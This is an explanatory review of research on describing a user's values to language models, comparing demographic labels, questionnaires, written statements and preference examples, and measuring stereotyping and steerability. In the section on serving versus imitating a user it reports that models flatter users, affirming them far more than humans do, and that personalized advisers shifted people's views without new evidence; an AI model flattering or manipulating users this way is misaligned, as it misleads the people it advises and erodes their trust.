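# Describing a User's Values to a Language Model: Demographics, Value Questionnaires, Written Statements and Preference Examples

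## What it means to give a model a user's values as its target

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, having learned from an enormous body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Before releasing a model, the developer usually trains it further on people's judgments of its answers, so that it gives more of the kind they rated highly. But raters disagree, and Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steerable Pluralism* that the usual methods can reflect their preferences only on average.

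Averaging does little harm when a user asks how to convert ounces to grams, but people also ask chatbots about quarrels, careers and ageing parents. A good answer to those questions depends partly on the user's values, which are the things she treats as important across many situations, such as independence or loyalty to family. A model can take her values into account only if it gets some description of them.

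Chatbot products already have a place for a description of the user's values. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) mentions ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context", and a chatbot may also draw on its memory of earlier conversations. It is harder to decide what the description should contain. A user could supply her age and religion, her scores on a psychologist's questionnaire, a paragraph about herself, or a record of which answers she liked in the past.

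### Default values and steerability

A model's default values are the values its answers express when it knows nothing about the user. Its steerability is how far those answers move toward a specified set of values once someone supplies one. A model that is hard to steer might still suit a user whose views happen to be close to its defaults, but it would barely adapt to a user with different views.

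Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured the two properties separately. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans, put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option. Then they compared that spread of probabilities with the spread of answers among real respondents, both for the country and for 60 demographic groups. The score for one question is

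1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options and W (the Wasserstein distance) is the least work it takes to turn one spread into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how many steps along the answer scale it has to go. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Counting the steps matters. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that answers "A fair amount" is wrong, but less wrong than one that answers "Not at all".

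Without any description of a user, all nine models were further from the American public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent attenders of religious services. To test steerability, the researchers picked 500 contentious questions and told the models which of 22 groups to answer for. They tried three wordings of the instruction and kept the best one for each question, which is a generous way to score. Most of the models improved a little, but by roughly the same amount for every group, so a model that had matched some groups worse than others still did.

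Those models are long out of use, but newer results give little reason to think that the problem went away with them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) covers 23 models on subjective rating tasks. Without demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated people. Adding a demographic profile moved the ratings toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

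Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named the ability that these studies found lacking. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, they call it steerable pluralism. They distinguish it from Overton pluralism, in which a model gives the full range of reasonable answers, and from distributional pluralism, in which it gives each answer as often as some population does. They define steerable pluralism with respect to a set of attributes, such as cultures, schools of thought or particular values. A model meets the definition if, given a question and an attribute from the set, it produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute, meaning that the response is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. They argue that a model that cannot be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who do not share it. They also warn that defining attributes too broadly risks stereotyping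 the people they represent.

Researchers disagree about whether a single person's values can serve as *a* in the definition. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as steerable pluralism, and Adams and colleagues use the term for a model that adapts to an individual from a few examples. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, treat personalization as a neighbouring field, because predicting one user well is no evidence that a system represents the disagreements of a population. That is a fair objection to claims about populations, but it doesn't apply when a response only has to suit the user who asked for it. The definition works unchanged with that user's values as *a*.

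### Specification, channel and test

Any attempt to steer a model toward one person's values has a specification, which is the information the model receives about whose values to serve, and a channel, which is how that information reaches the model. It also needs a test of whether the model's answers moved closer to that person's values.

The simplest method is prompting, which puts the specification in the text the model receives before it answers. Deleting that text removes the effect. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers calculate how the activations differ between responses that express a value and responses that do not, then add that difference to the activations while the model generates a response.

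Other channels involve training. Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, using pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. The common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed, so it is practical to keep a separate adapter for each value or user. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned numbers that takes the place of words in a prompt and can't be read as text.

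Keeping specification and channel apart prevents the common mistake of treating a poor score with one channel as strong evidence that a description of the user is worthless. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sent the same people's questionnaire scores to a model through several channels. They measured how closely the importance ranking of values expressed in its responses matched the user's own, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Naming the relevant values in the prompt gave 0.37, and adding LoRA adapters trained with DPO raised that to 0.52 with the same description of the user.

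As for the test, "Movement Is Not Fidelity", as a heading in Wu and Bodhwani's survey has it. They propose subtracting one distance from another:

Δ = D(default answers, human answers) − D(steered answers, human answers)

Here D is any suitable measure of distance, and a positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the people it was meant to match. Suppose a user's real answer on a five-point scale is 4, and the model answers 3 by default but 1 when given her description. The model responded strongly to the description but moved away from her answer, so Δ is 1 − 3 = −2. For an individual, the human answers have to be held-out judgments, meaning judgments she made that the researchers kept from the model.

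### One user, four descriptions

Maria, an invented user, is a 58-year-old retired nurse in Texas, a Catholic and a Republican voter. Her father is 86 and has started to fall. She asks a chatbot whether she should move him into a care home. The chatbot might have information about her in any of four forms.

| Kind of specification | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | Female, 58, Texas, retired nurse, Catholic, Republican |
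| Questionnaire profile (extract) | Self-direction +1.2, benevolence +1.0, security +0.2, tradition −0.6, power −1.5 |
| Written value profile | "Dad has run his own life for 86 years and I'm not about to start running it for him. I go to Mass every Sunday, but nobody at church tells me what a good daughter does." |
| Preference examples | On her grandson leaving college, she chose the response that suggested asking him what he wanted over the one that urged her to talk him out of it. On her knee operation, she chose the response that set out the risks and left the decision to her over the one that told her to follow the surgeon. On her late mother's ring, she chose the response in favour of keeping it in the family over the one in favour of selling it. |

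The questionnaire scores are relative to Maria's own average, so a plus sign marks a value that matters more to her than most values do. Self-direction means choosing one's own course, and tradition means keeping up the customs of family and religion. Researchers collected preference examples on a large scale in the PRISM dataset, which links people's profiles to their reactions to chatbot responses.

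Someone who had only the labels would probably guess that Maria ranks tradition high, and might answer that a daughter's place is at her father's side. Her scores put self-direction well above tradition, but they don't show whether the self-direction at stake is her own, which full-time care would limit, or that of her father, who may want to stay in his house. Her written statement comes much closer to settling that. Her past choices fit the scores in two cases, but in the one about the ring she chose the response that followed family custom. Recorded choices don't include reasons, so she may have picked that response just because it was shorter.

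### Generalization and stereotyping

Maria has never told the chatbot what she thinks about care homes. A specification of her values is useful only if it helps with questions that were not used to make it, such as whether she would approve of a care home. Generalization means success on questions, formats, topics or times other than those the specification was based on.

Stereotyping means treating group membership as a stronger predictor of a person's values than it is among real people. Group membership does carry some information, so the comparison with real people is essential. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in US survey data, but 60 to 69% in the answers of models simulating the same people.

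A description of a user can improve a model's predictions and still lead it to stereotype people. Imagine 100 people with exactly Maria's labels, of whom 70 put tradition above self-direction. A model that guesses at random without the labels is right about 50 of them. If it uses the labels and answers "tradition" every time, it is right about 70, and the improvement may well carry over to new questions. But it ignores all the variation among these people and wrongly describes 30 of them, including Maria, as putting tradition first. Conversely, a model that had only memorized Maria's three choices would stereotype nobody, but it could not predict her views on care homes.

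Real models show the same split. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and compared the models' answers with each respondent's own. The profiles improved the match for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. The researchers estimated a baseline of about 50% from human answers alone. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the profiles lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.55, and the model's answers were still closer to the group's than the respondent's own were in 69% of cases.

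Matching a population's answers question by question doesn't ensure that a model represents the individuals in it either. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys as people with given demographic attributes. They then found the simulated respondent most similar to each real one. In the main settings, all six models produced nearest matches that were further from the real people than those from a crude baseline that drew each answer independently from the true frequencies. Such a simulation can easily fail to include anyone like Maria, whose combination of answers is not what her labels would suggest.

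### Serving a user and imitating one

A model that predicts what Maria would say is imitating her. Serving her means helping her decide well by standards she accepts, which may include telling her things she would not have said herself, such as that the falls will probably get worse or that her father might like the company.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an assistant should meet the standards proper to a good assistant, and that a user's preferences are only data from which a machine can learn those standards. On this view, reproducing the user's preferences is not enough, though it would be if the preferences themselves were the target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds the practical worry that a system with access only to what people choose, and not to what they would ideally want, may satisfy their short-term goals at the expense of their long-term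 well-being.

One objection is that somebody then has to decide what is good for Maria, and a software company is poorly suited to do that. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to speak frankly and to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". One way to respect that is to use Maria's values as the standard for the advice and let her decide what is good for her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state a similar goal, which is "not to predict user choices" but to make the priorities expressed in a response match the user's.

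Experiments on advice suggest that the distinction matters. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that 11 models took the user's side 49% more often than human respondents did. More than 2,400 people then talked with flattering or non-flattering models. They found the flattering responses more trustworthy and were more inclined to return, but the flattery also left them surer that they had been right and less willing to apologize. If Maria chose some of her preference examples partly because they flattered her, a model that learns from them can match her choices better by flattering her.

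Knowing more about users also does not reliably make the advice better for them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. When the model had their personal details, 77.7% later reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. People who got personalized advice also reported higher well-being than those who got advice without personalization. But two to three weeks later, the people who had received advice were no better off than a control group who had chatted about their hobbies.

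Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants noticed when the model had a summary of their survey answers or earlier conversations, but they rated its responses no more appropriate than those of a model with neither, and their opinion of its usefulness rose no faster. Both trials used broad personal information rather than a description of the user's values, so they are only indirectly relevant to Maria's case.

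Personal information can also make a model more influential without making it more correct. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser that drew on the user's context moved people's rankings toward its own without offering new evidence, and noticing the personalization did not protect them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh raise the same concern about value profiles, which could be used to persuade Maria as well as to help her.

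Most studies of specifications still test prediction, because it is easy to check whether the model's answer matches the user's. A match on held-out judgments is evidence that the description carried information about the user. Without that information, a model would begin the care-home conversation with mistaken assumptions about what Maria values. Finding out whether its advice was good would require asking Maria and her father some months later how they were getting on.

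## What demographic descriptions predict about an individual

Labels are the easiest of Maria's four descriptions to collect. Her account details may already include her age and location, and she can supply the rest in a minute without thinking about her values.

### How to build a demographic prompt

The shortest demographic prompts contain one attribute. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences such as "The user is {gender}" in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation) and "I am {gender}" in the user's own message. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tests a line that gives only a country, "The user is from [Country]".

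Other prompts combine several attributes. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists race, age, gender and education, for example "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 attributes, including marital status, income bracket, occupation and religion. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses up to 31 sentences such as "I'm an immigrant to this country". To simulate a survey, researchers often tell the model to answer as a member of a group instead of telling it that the user belongs to one.

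Argyle and colleagues did much to popularize such simulations with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short life stories assembled from the answers of real American survey respondents, and had it complete each story with a vote. The simulated votes closely matched the ones the respondents had reported. This appealed to social scientists because simulated respondents cost far less than real ones. But the life stories included party and political ideology, which predict a person's vote better than almost any other label.

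Matching average answers is also a fairly weak test, as Kumagae and Kaneko's results suggest. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, phi-3, 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They steered it toward ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, using either a prompt or LoRA adapters trained on Reddit posts by members of the group. The adapters came closer than the prompts to the groups' real answers on individual questions, but neither method reproduced the correlations between questions, such as whether groups that rate family as very important also favour respect for authority.

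### From the group to the person

A group average is informative about a member only to the extent that members resemble one another. Statisticians split the variation in a set of answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

Let R² be the share of the total variation in views that lies between groups. If a model predicts that everyone holds their group's average view, its typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from predicting the overall average for everyone. With an R² of 10%, the typical error is only 5% smaller. Halving the error would require an R² of 75%. Inferring a person's characteristics from data about groups is known as the ecological fallacy, and it is most misleading when R² is low.

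Country matters less than many people expect for the kind of values in Maria's questionnaire profile. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared answers from students and teachers in 67 countries and from representative samples in 19 European countries and 62 countries worldwide. They found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture, in the sense of meanings that people in a country share.

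*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested whether people in different countries have different things in mind when they endorse the same abstract values, by asking them for concrete examples of each value. In most cases, the examples varied more within countries than between them.

Gender and age separate people even less. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared groups on 22 measures, including values, and found that the answers of men and women overlapped by 97% on average, and those of different age groups by 96%. With a 97% overlap, someone guessing from a single answer whether a man or a woman gave it would be right about 51.5% of the time. There are exceptions, such as stimulation (the value of excitement and novelty), on which the overlap between people born in 1946 or earlier and people born after 1990 was only 65%.

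People's values also change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people over 11 years. About half of the variation in their value scores was between people, and the other half was within the same person over time, which a label such as gender can't capture.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on survey answers from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and it identified a respondent's country correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The classifier can do this even though country makes little difference to values, because it has all of a person's answers and many small differences add up. A model given a demographic prompt has to do the reverse and predict each answer from the country.

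### Which questions labels help with

How much a demographic label helps depends on the question. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in people's judgments could be explained by their demographic and similar attributes. For many tasks in which people rate or classify text, these attributes explained less than 10%. On survey questions where they explained more, large models given the attributes in a prompt captured up to 81% of the variance in human responses. Where the attributes explained little, adding them to the prompt had little effect. At least some failures of demographic prompts therefore come from the labels themselves, and a better model would not fix those failures.

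Party is a strong guide to how people vote and to many of their views on disputed policies, but a much weaker guide to what they treat as important in life. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, by Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, found in data on 20,464 people that personal values shared 8% of their variance with the position of the voter's party on cultural issues and 4% with its position on economic issues. Knowing that Maria votes Republican would help a chatbot guess her opinion of a tax bill, but would help far less in guessing whether she would put her father's independence ahead of his safety.

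Groups can still differ in how they judge a chatbot's responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. Such differences matter to a developer who has recruited raters from only one group. But they are differences between averages, and the ratings of individuals in two groups can overlap a great deal even when the averages are well apart.

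Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether training could help a model use demographic labels better. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

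Demographic labels improved predictions on all five tasks when the model was tested on new texts rated by people already in the training data. ID numbers improved predictions much more, and adding the labels to the ID numbers gave no substantial gain. The labels had negligible benefit when the model was tested on people who were not in the training data.

Orlikowski and colleagues separated raters whose combination of labels was unique in the test data from raters who shared a common combination, and found that nearly all the gain came from the unique raters. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the four labels identify her, and the model can learn her personal habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. Adding more attributes when evaluating demographic prompts makes more people unique, which can make the labels look more predictive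 than they are.

The raters were all American, and judging whether an email is polite differs from deciding what matters in life. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which demographic labels did lead to better predictions than ID numbers, so the pattern may depend on the data.

Jiang and colleagues tested predictions of answers closer to values. They turned 253 questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death" and had models predict which statements 800 respondents had chosen on held-out questions. The table gives accuracy when they grouped the answers by broad direction, such as agreeing or disagreeing.

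| Method of prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic statements only | 60.3% |
| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training on demographic statements | 67.4% |

Demographic statements improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as 50 of the person's own value statements did. This gain is less impressive when compared with the fourth row, a method that uses no information about the person and gives everyone the same answer. GPT-4o's default answers evidently differed somewhat from what people usually say, so part of the gain from demographic statements may have come from a shift toward common human answers rather than from anything specific to the individual.

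The last row is a better estimate of how much the labels themselves can predict. A much smaller model, trained on real respondents' labels and answers, beat the worldwide favourite by 2.4 points, a real but small gain. A model trained on people's own value statements instead of labels reached 73.5%.

### Keeping only the combinations that agree

Zhu and colleagues make the best case for demographics, though they agree that a country label hides too much disagreement. In the US, they found widespread disagreement on nearly half of the World Values Survey questions. They therefore use many attributes at once and train only on combinations whose members agree. "American" alone may predict little, but "American, 58, female, Catholic, retired, widowed, middle income" could pick out people with much more in common.

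They measure agreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people with a given profile who chose answer i. H is 0 when they all gave the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. For each profile and each question, Zhu and colleagues discarded the data if H was above 0, so a single dissenter was enough. This removed about 9.2% of the samples. The resulting corpus has 56,152 samples from 10 countries, chosen to differ widely in culture, and covers 16 value questions.

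They then trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on it. Given a profile and a question, the model must identify which attributes bear on the question, then assess how well each option fits the person, and finally pick one. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes those that scored above the batch average more likely. An answer earns credit only if it is exactly right, plus a small bonus for the correct format. A version that gave partial credit for near misses did worse.

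Zhu and colleagues tested generalization in three ways:

- **New profiles.** On 6,240 samples with combinations of attributes absent from training, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.6% accuracy. The much larger DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 45.1%, and GPT-4o, which is now an old model, reached 48.5%.
- **New countries.** On 7,973 samples from eight countries absent from training, such as Nigeria and Iran, training improved accuracy by 5.3% for the largest model and 16.2% for the smallest.
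- **New values.** On 7,340 samples about seven kinds of values absent from training, accuracy improved at every model size, though the overall spread of answers became slightly less realistic in the two larger models.

When Zhu and colleagues switched a person's income between high and low and kept the other ten attributes the same, the trained models also changed their answers about religion or trust less often than the untrained ones did. That is a good sign, since people rarely change their religion when their income changes.

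These are good results for such a small model, and the test on new countries suggests that some links between circumstances and values hold across borders. But the filter is weaker than its description suggests, because only about 32.8% of the samples shared their profile with anyone else. Each of the rest was a group of one, with nobody to disagree, so the filter could not show that other people with the same 11 attributes would have answered the same way.

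The filter also makes the first test easier, because Zhu and colleagues took the new profiles from the same filtered data, which excluded known cases of people with identical labels and different answers. If the survey had included Maria and another woman with exactly her attributes who put tradition first, the filter would have removed both women's answers to that question from the training and test data. A real chatbot's users would include both women. Even without such cases, the model was wrong more than half the time.

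Filtering did help with learning, as a 4-billion-parameter model reached 47.9% accuracy when trained on the strictly filtered data and 46.5% when the data also included profiles with a majority view and some dissent. Accuracy was lowest on the questions where people's answers were most spread out, with a correlation of −0.857 between spread and accuracy. Those are often the questions where a user would most want a model to know her own view. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles describe "Sociological Roles" and not "Psychological Individuals".

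### Steering toward a country

PLURAL, a dataset that Agarwal and colleagues built, is instead meant to make a model's values more typical of a country. It replaces the bare country label with survey answers from people in that country.

The dataset is based on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population on sex, age and education. They kept only questions about what people ought to do, such as which qualities children should learn at home. For each person and each set of related questions, a language model wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the person's answers and one that did not. A second step expanded the responses into chatbot-style replies. The dataset contains about 500,000 pairs of responses. Agarwal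 and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries.

They checked the models against GLOBE, an older study of over 17,300 middle managers that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how far people accept unequal power. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between the model's scores and the country's:

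error = (1/9) Σ |m_d − g_d|

where m_d is the model's mean score on dimension d and g_d is the country's. Training on PLURAL reduced this error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the untrained model which country the user was from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of those reductions was statistically significant. Real survey answers seem to be what made the difference. In a separate comparison for India with equal amounts of training data, dilemmas based on invented personas cut the error by 7.0%, and dilemmas based on survey respondents cut it by 18.1%.

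People in three of the countries also compared responses from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. The estimated probability that they picked the trained model's response was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not significantly above chance. The comparison used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would probably be harder to notice in ordinary use.

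The evaluators answered the question "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" An Indian evaluator could correctly choose a response that she disliked. Agarwal and colleagues chose this wording because their evaluators were younger and more often male than the population. It is a sensible test of a country profile, but it does not show whether the trained model would suit any particular Indian better. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it would, since it found that individual preferences varied widely within each of five countries, including India and Brazil.

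The five trained models reproduced even the differences between countries only weakly. They preserved about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles, and a different training method raised that to 30%. The Indian and Japanese models were much more similar to each other than India and Japan are.

### The same label, conveyed in different ways

A label's effect on a model depends on how the model receives it, even when the label is informative. Weeber and colleagues conveyed the same attribute in six ways. Four used a typical name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, written either by real members of the group (taken from PRISM) or by a language model. Each simulated user had one attribute, either a gender, a race or an age. Seven models then answered 1,666 questions, such as whether to see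 a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was at fault in a quarrel described on Reddit.

Overall, responses were similar whichever cue the model received, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. But whether models treated groups differently depended largely on the cue. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, groups differed significantly in one when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real conversation history, and in 20 when it was an explicit statement by the user.

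Which groups differed also depended on the cue. Real conversation histories produced differences in nine cases, and in only two of these did any other cue produce exactly the same differences. On the Reddit quarrels and on writing about political issues, the difference between Black and White users ran in opposite directions under conversation histories and explicit statements. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

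For most of these questions, the user's group should not have affected the answer, so the study doesn't measure how well labels capture anyone's values. It does show that describing an experiment is incomplete without saying how the model learned the user's gender, because a result obtained with an explicit label in the prompt may not hold for a user whose gender the model could only infer from her name or writing. On the Reddit quarrels, every kind of cue also made models agree with the community's verdict less often than with no cue, by up to seven percentage points.

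Demographic labels are therefore a weak first guess about a user's values. They are useful mainly when the question is closely related to the label and the user hasn't said or chosen anything that bears on it more directly. Labels can also serve as plain facts, but a prompt doesn't show which use the writer intends. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicit mention of a label as a signal to adapt the answer, even when the label is irrelevant to the question. If Maria writes that she is a 58-year-old retired nurse, she may just want the chatbot to skip explaining how to help a man up after a fall. She has not asked it to assume that she thinks like other retired nurses.

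## How demographic labels turn into stereotypes

A chatbot that assumes Maria thinks like other retired nurses can misjudge her in several ways. It may treat retired nurses as all alike, or greatly exaggerate how much they differ from other people. Its picture of them may also come mostly from people who have never been nurses.

### Flattening, exaggeration and misportrayal

Flattening means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. Exaggeration means portraying groups as more different from one another than they are. Misportrayal means describing a group as outsiders picture it rather than as its members would describe themselves.

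These errors are easy to confuse in data. Suppose a survey asks equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants how strongly they agree, from 1 to 5, that grown children should take in an ageing parent. The table gives invented results for real people and for three faulty models.

| | Catholic average | Protestant average | Spread within each group (standard deviation) | Share of variation between groups |
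|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Flattening | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Exaggeration | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Misportrayal | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4% |

Shrinking the spread within groups raises R² (last column) just as much as moving the group averages further apart, so R² alone can't distinguish flattening from exaggeration. It also can't detect misportrayal, since the misportraying model reverses the difference between the groups and still has the correct R² of 4%.

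Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for flattening and misportrayal in an early large study, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 people in the US and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then wrote 100 responses to each question for each identity.

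To look for misportrayal, the researchers checked whether a model's responses were more like group members' own answers or outsiders' imitations of them. When the model was asked what life is like for the group in America, its responses as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people and, on political questions, in 32 of 48 for non-binary people and 26 of 48 for women. The effect did not appear in narrower tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic.

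When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". That is a sighted person's idea of how blindness might affect someone's politics. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace such responses to the training text, which seldom records who wrote it. When a web page mentions blind people, the writer may well be sighted, so a model learns more from other people's descriptions of blind people than from their own writing.

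They also found flattening in all four models, on nearly every measure of variety. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions on a question. They attribute the flattening to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Both explanations should apply to any model trained mainly to predict web text, but the evidence comes from models that few people still use.

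### The homogenization rate

Zhong and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, on 55 questions, five from each of 11 parts of the World Values Survey. The models answered first with no information about the respondent, then with a profile giving age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and then with a conversation instead of the profile.

Their main measure of stereotyping is the homogenization rate, which is the share of users for whom

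d(m, c) < d(h, c)

where m is the model's set of answers for the user, h is the user's own set, and c is the group's typical set, made up of the median real answer to each question. The distance d covers all 55 questions together. The researchers calculated the rate separately for groups based on each of the six attributes and then averaged the results.

The human baseline comes from replacing the model's answers with those of another real member of the group. It is almost bound to be about 50%, because any two people picked at random from a group are equally likely to be the one nearer its centre.

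| Model | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, conversation | Correlation with own answers, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% | 44% | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 67% | 52% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
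| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 32% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

In the five models that became more accurate with profiles, homogenization rates ranged from 55% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rates. For all five models, the real labels gave significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones on all six attributes, so at least part of the pull was toward the respondent's own group. The test doesn't show how large that part was, and the typical answers of a broad group, such as everyone on one continent, may be close to those of the whole sample.

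Two further measures, variation within groups and differences between groups, help to separate flattening from exaggeration. With profiles, GPT-5.1 flattened groups but didn't exaggerate the differences between them. Its answers varied only 55% as much within groups as real people's did, and the differences between its groups were 95% of their real size. QwQ-32B exaggerated the differences between groups by 77% but had normal variety within them. Qwen2.5-72B made both errors.

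A high homogenization rate is not necessarily a fault, however. Suppose a model knows only that a woman belongs to a group whose answers to a question have variance σ². It could guess the group's average, or it could answer like a randomly chosen member and so preserve the group's variety. The expected squared errors are

- group average: σ²
- random member: 2σ²

The second error is twice as large because the woman's answer and the stranger's both vary. A model that always gave the group's typical answer would therefore make close to the best guess that labels allow, and its homogenization rate would be near 100%. To lower that rate to the human baseline of 50%, it would have to answer for her as a random stranger with the same labels would.

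Whether it matters that a model gives everyone in a group the typical answer depends on how the answers will be used. A researcher simulating a survey needs the variety in people's answers, which such a model loses. A chatbot that knows only Maria's demographic labels can't make a better guess than the typical answer, but it should drop that guess as soon as she says something that doesn't fit.

Zhong and colleagues always asked the models for a single option rather than probabilities, so their results can't distinguish a model that treats all members of a group as agreeing from one that accounts for their disagreement and picks the safest answer. They argue that the pursuit of accuracy can't explain the shift toward group centres, because Qwen2.5-7B shifted that way while its accuracy fell. That is a good argument about Qwen2.5-7B, but accuracy rose in the five models where they found the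 clearest stereotyping.

Conversation histories lowered the homogenization rate for all seven models, in GPT-5.1's case from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a conversation history respects individuality better than a list of labels. But models with lower rates did not always match the respondents better. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 both matched them slightly less well after a conversation than with no information, while Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate remained at 72%, matched them best.

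This may be due to how the researchers made the conversations. A language model played the respondent based on the demographic profile and asked a chatbot for career or investment advice. It invented any personal details beyond the profile. Those details could easily move the answers away from the group's centre, but could bring them closer to the real respondent's answers only by chance. The instructions also differed, since only the conversation prompt told the model to adopt the user's perspective.

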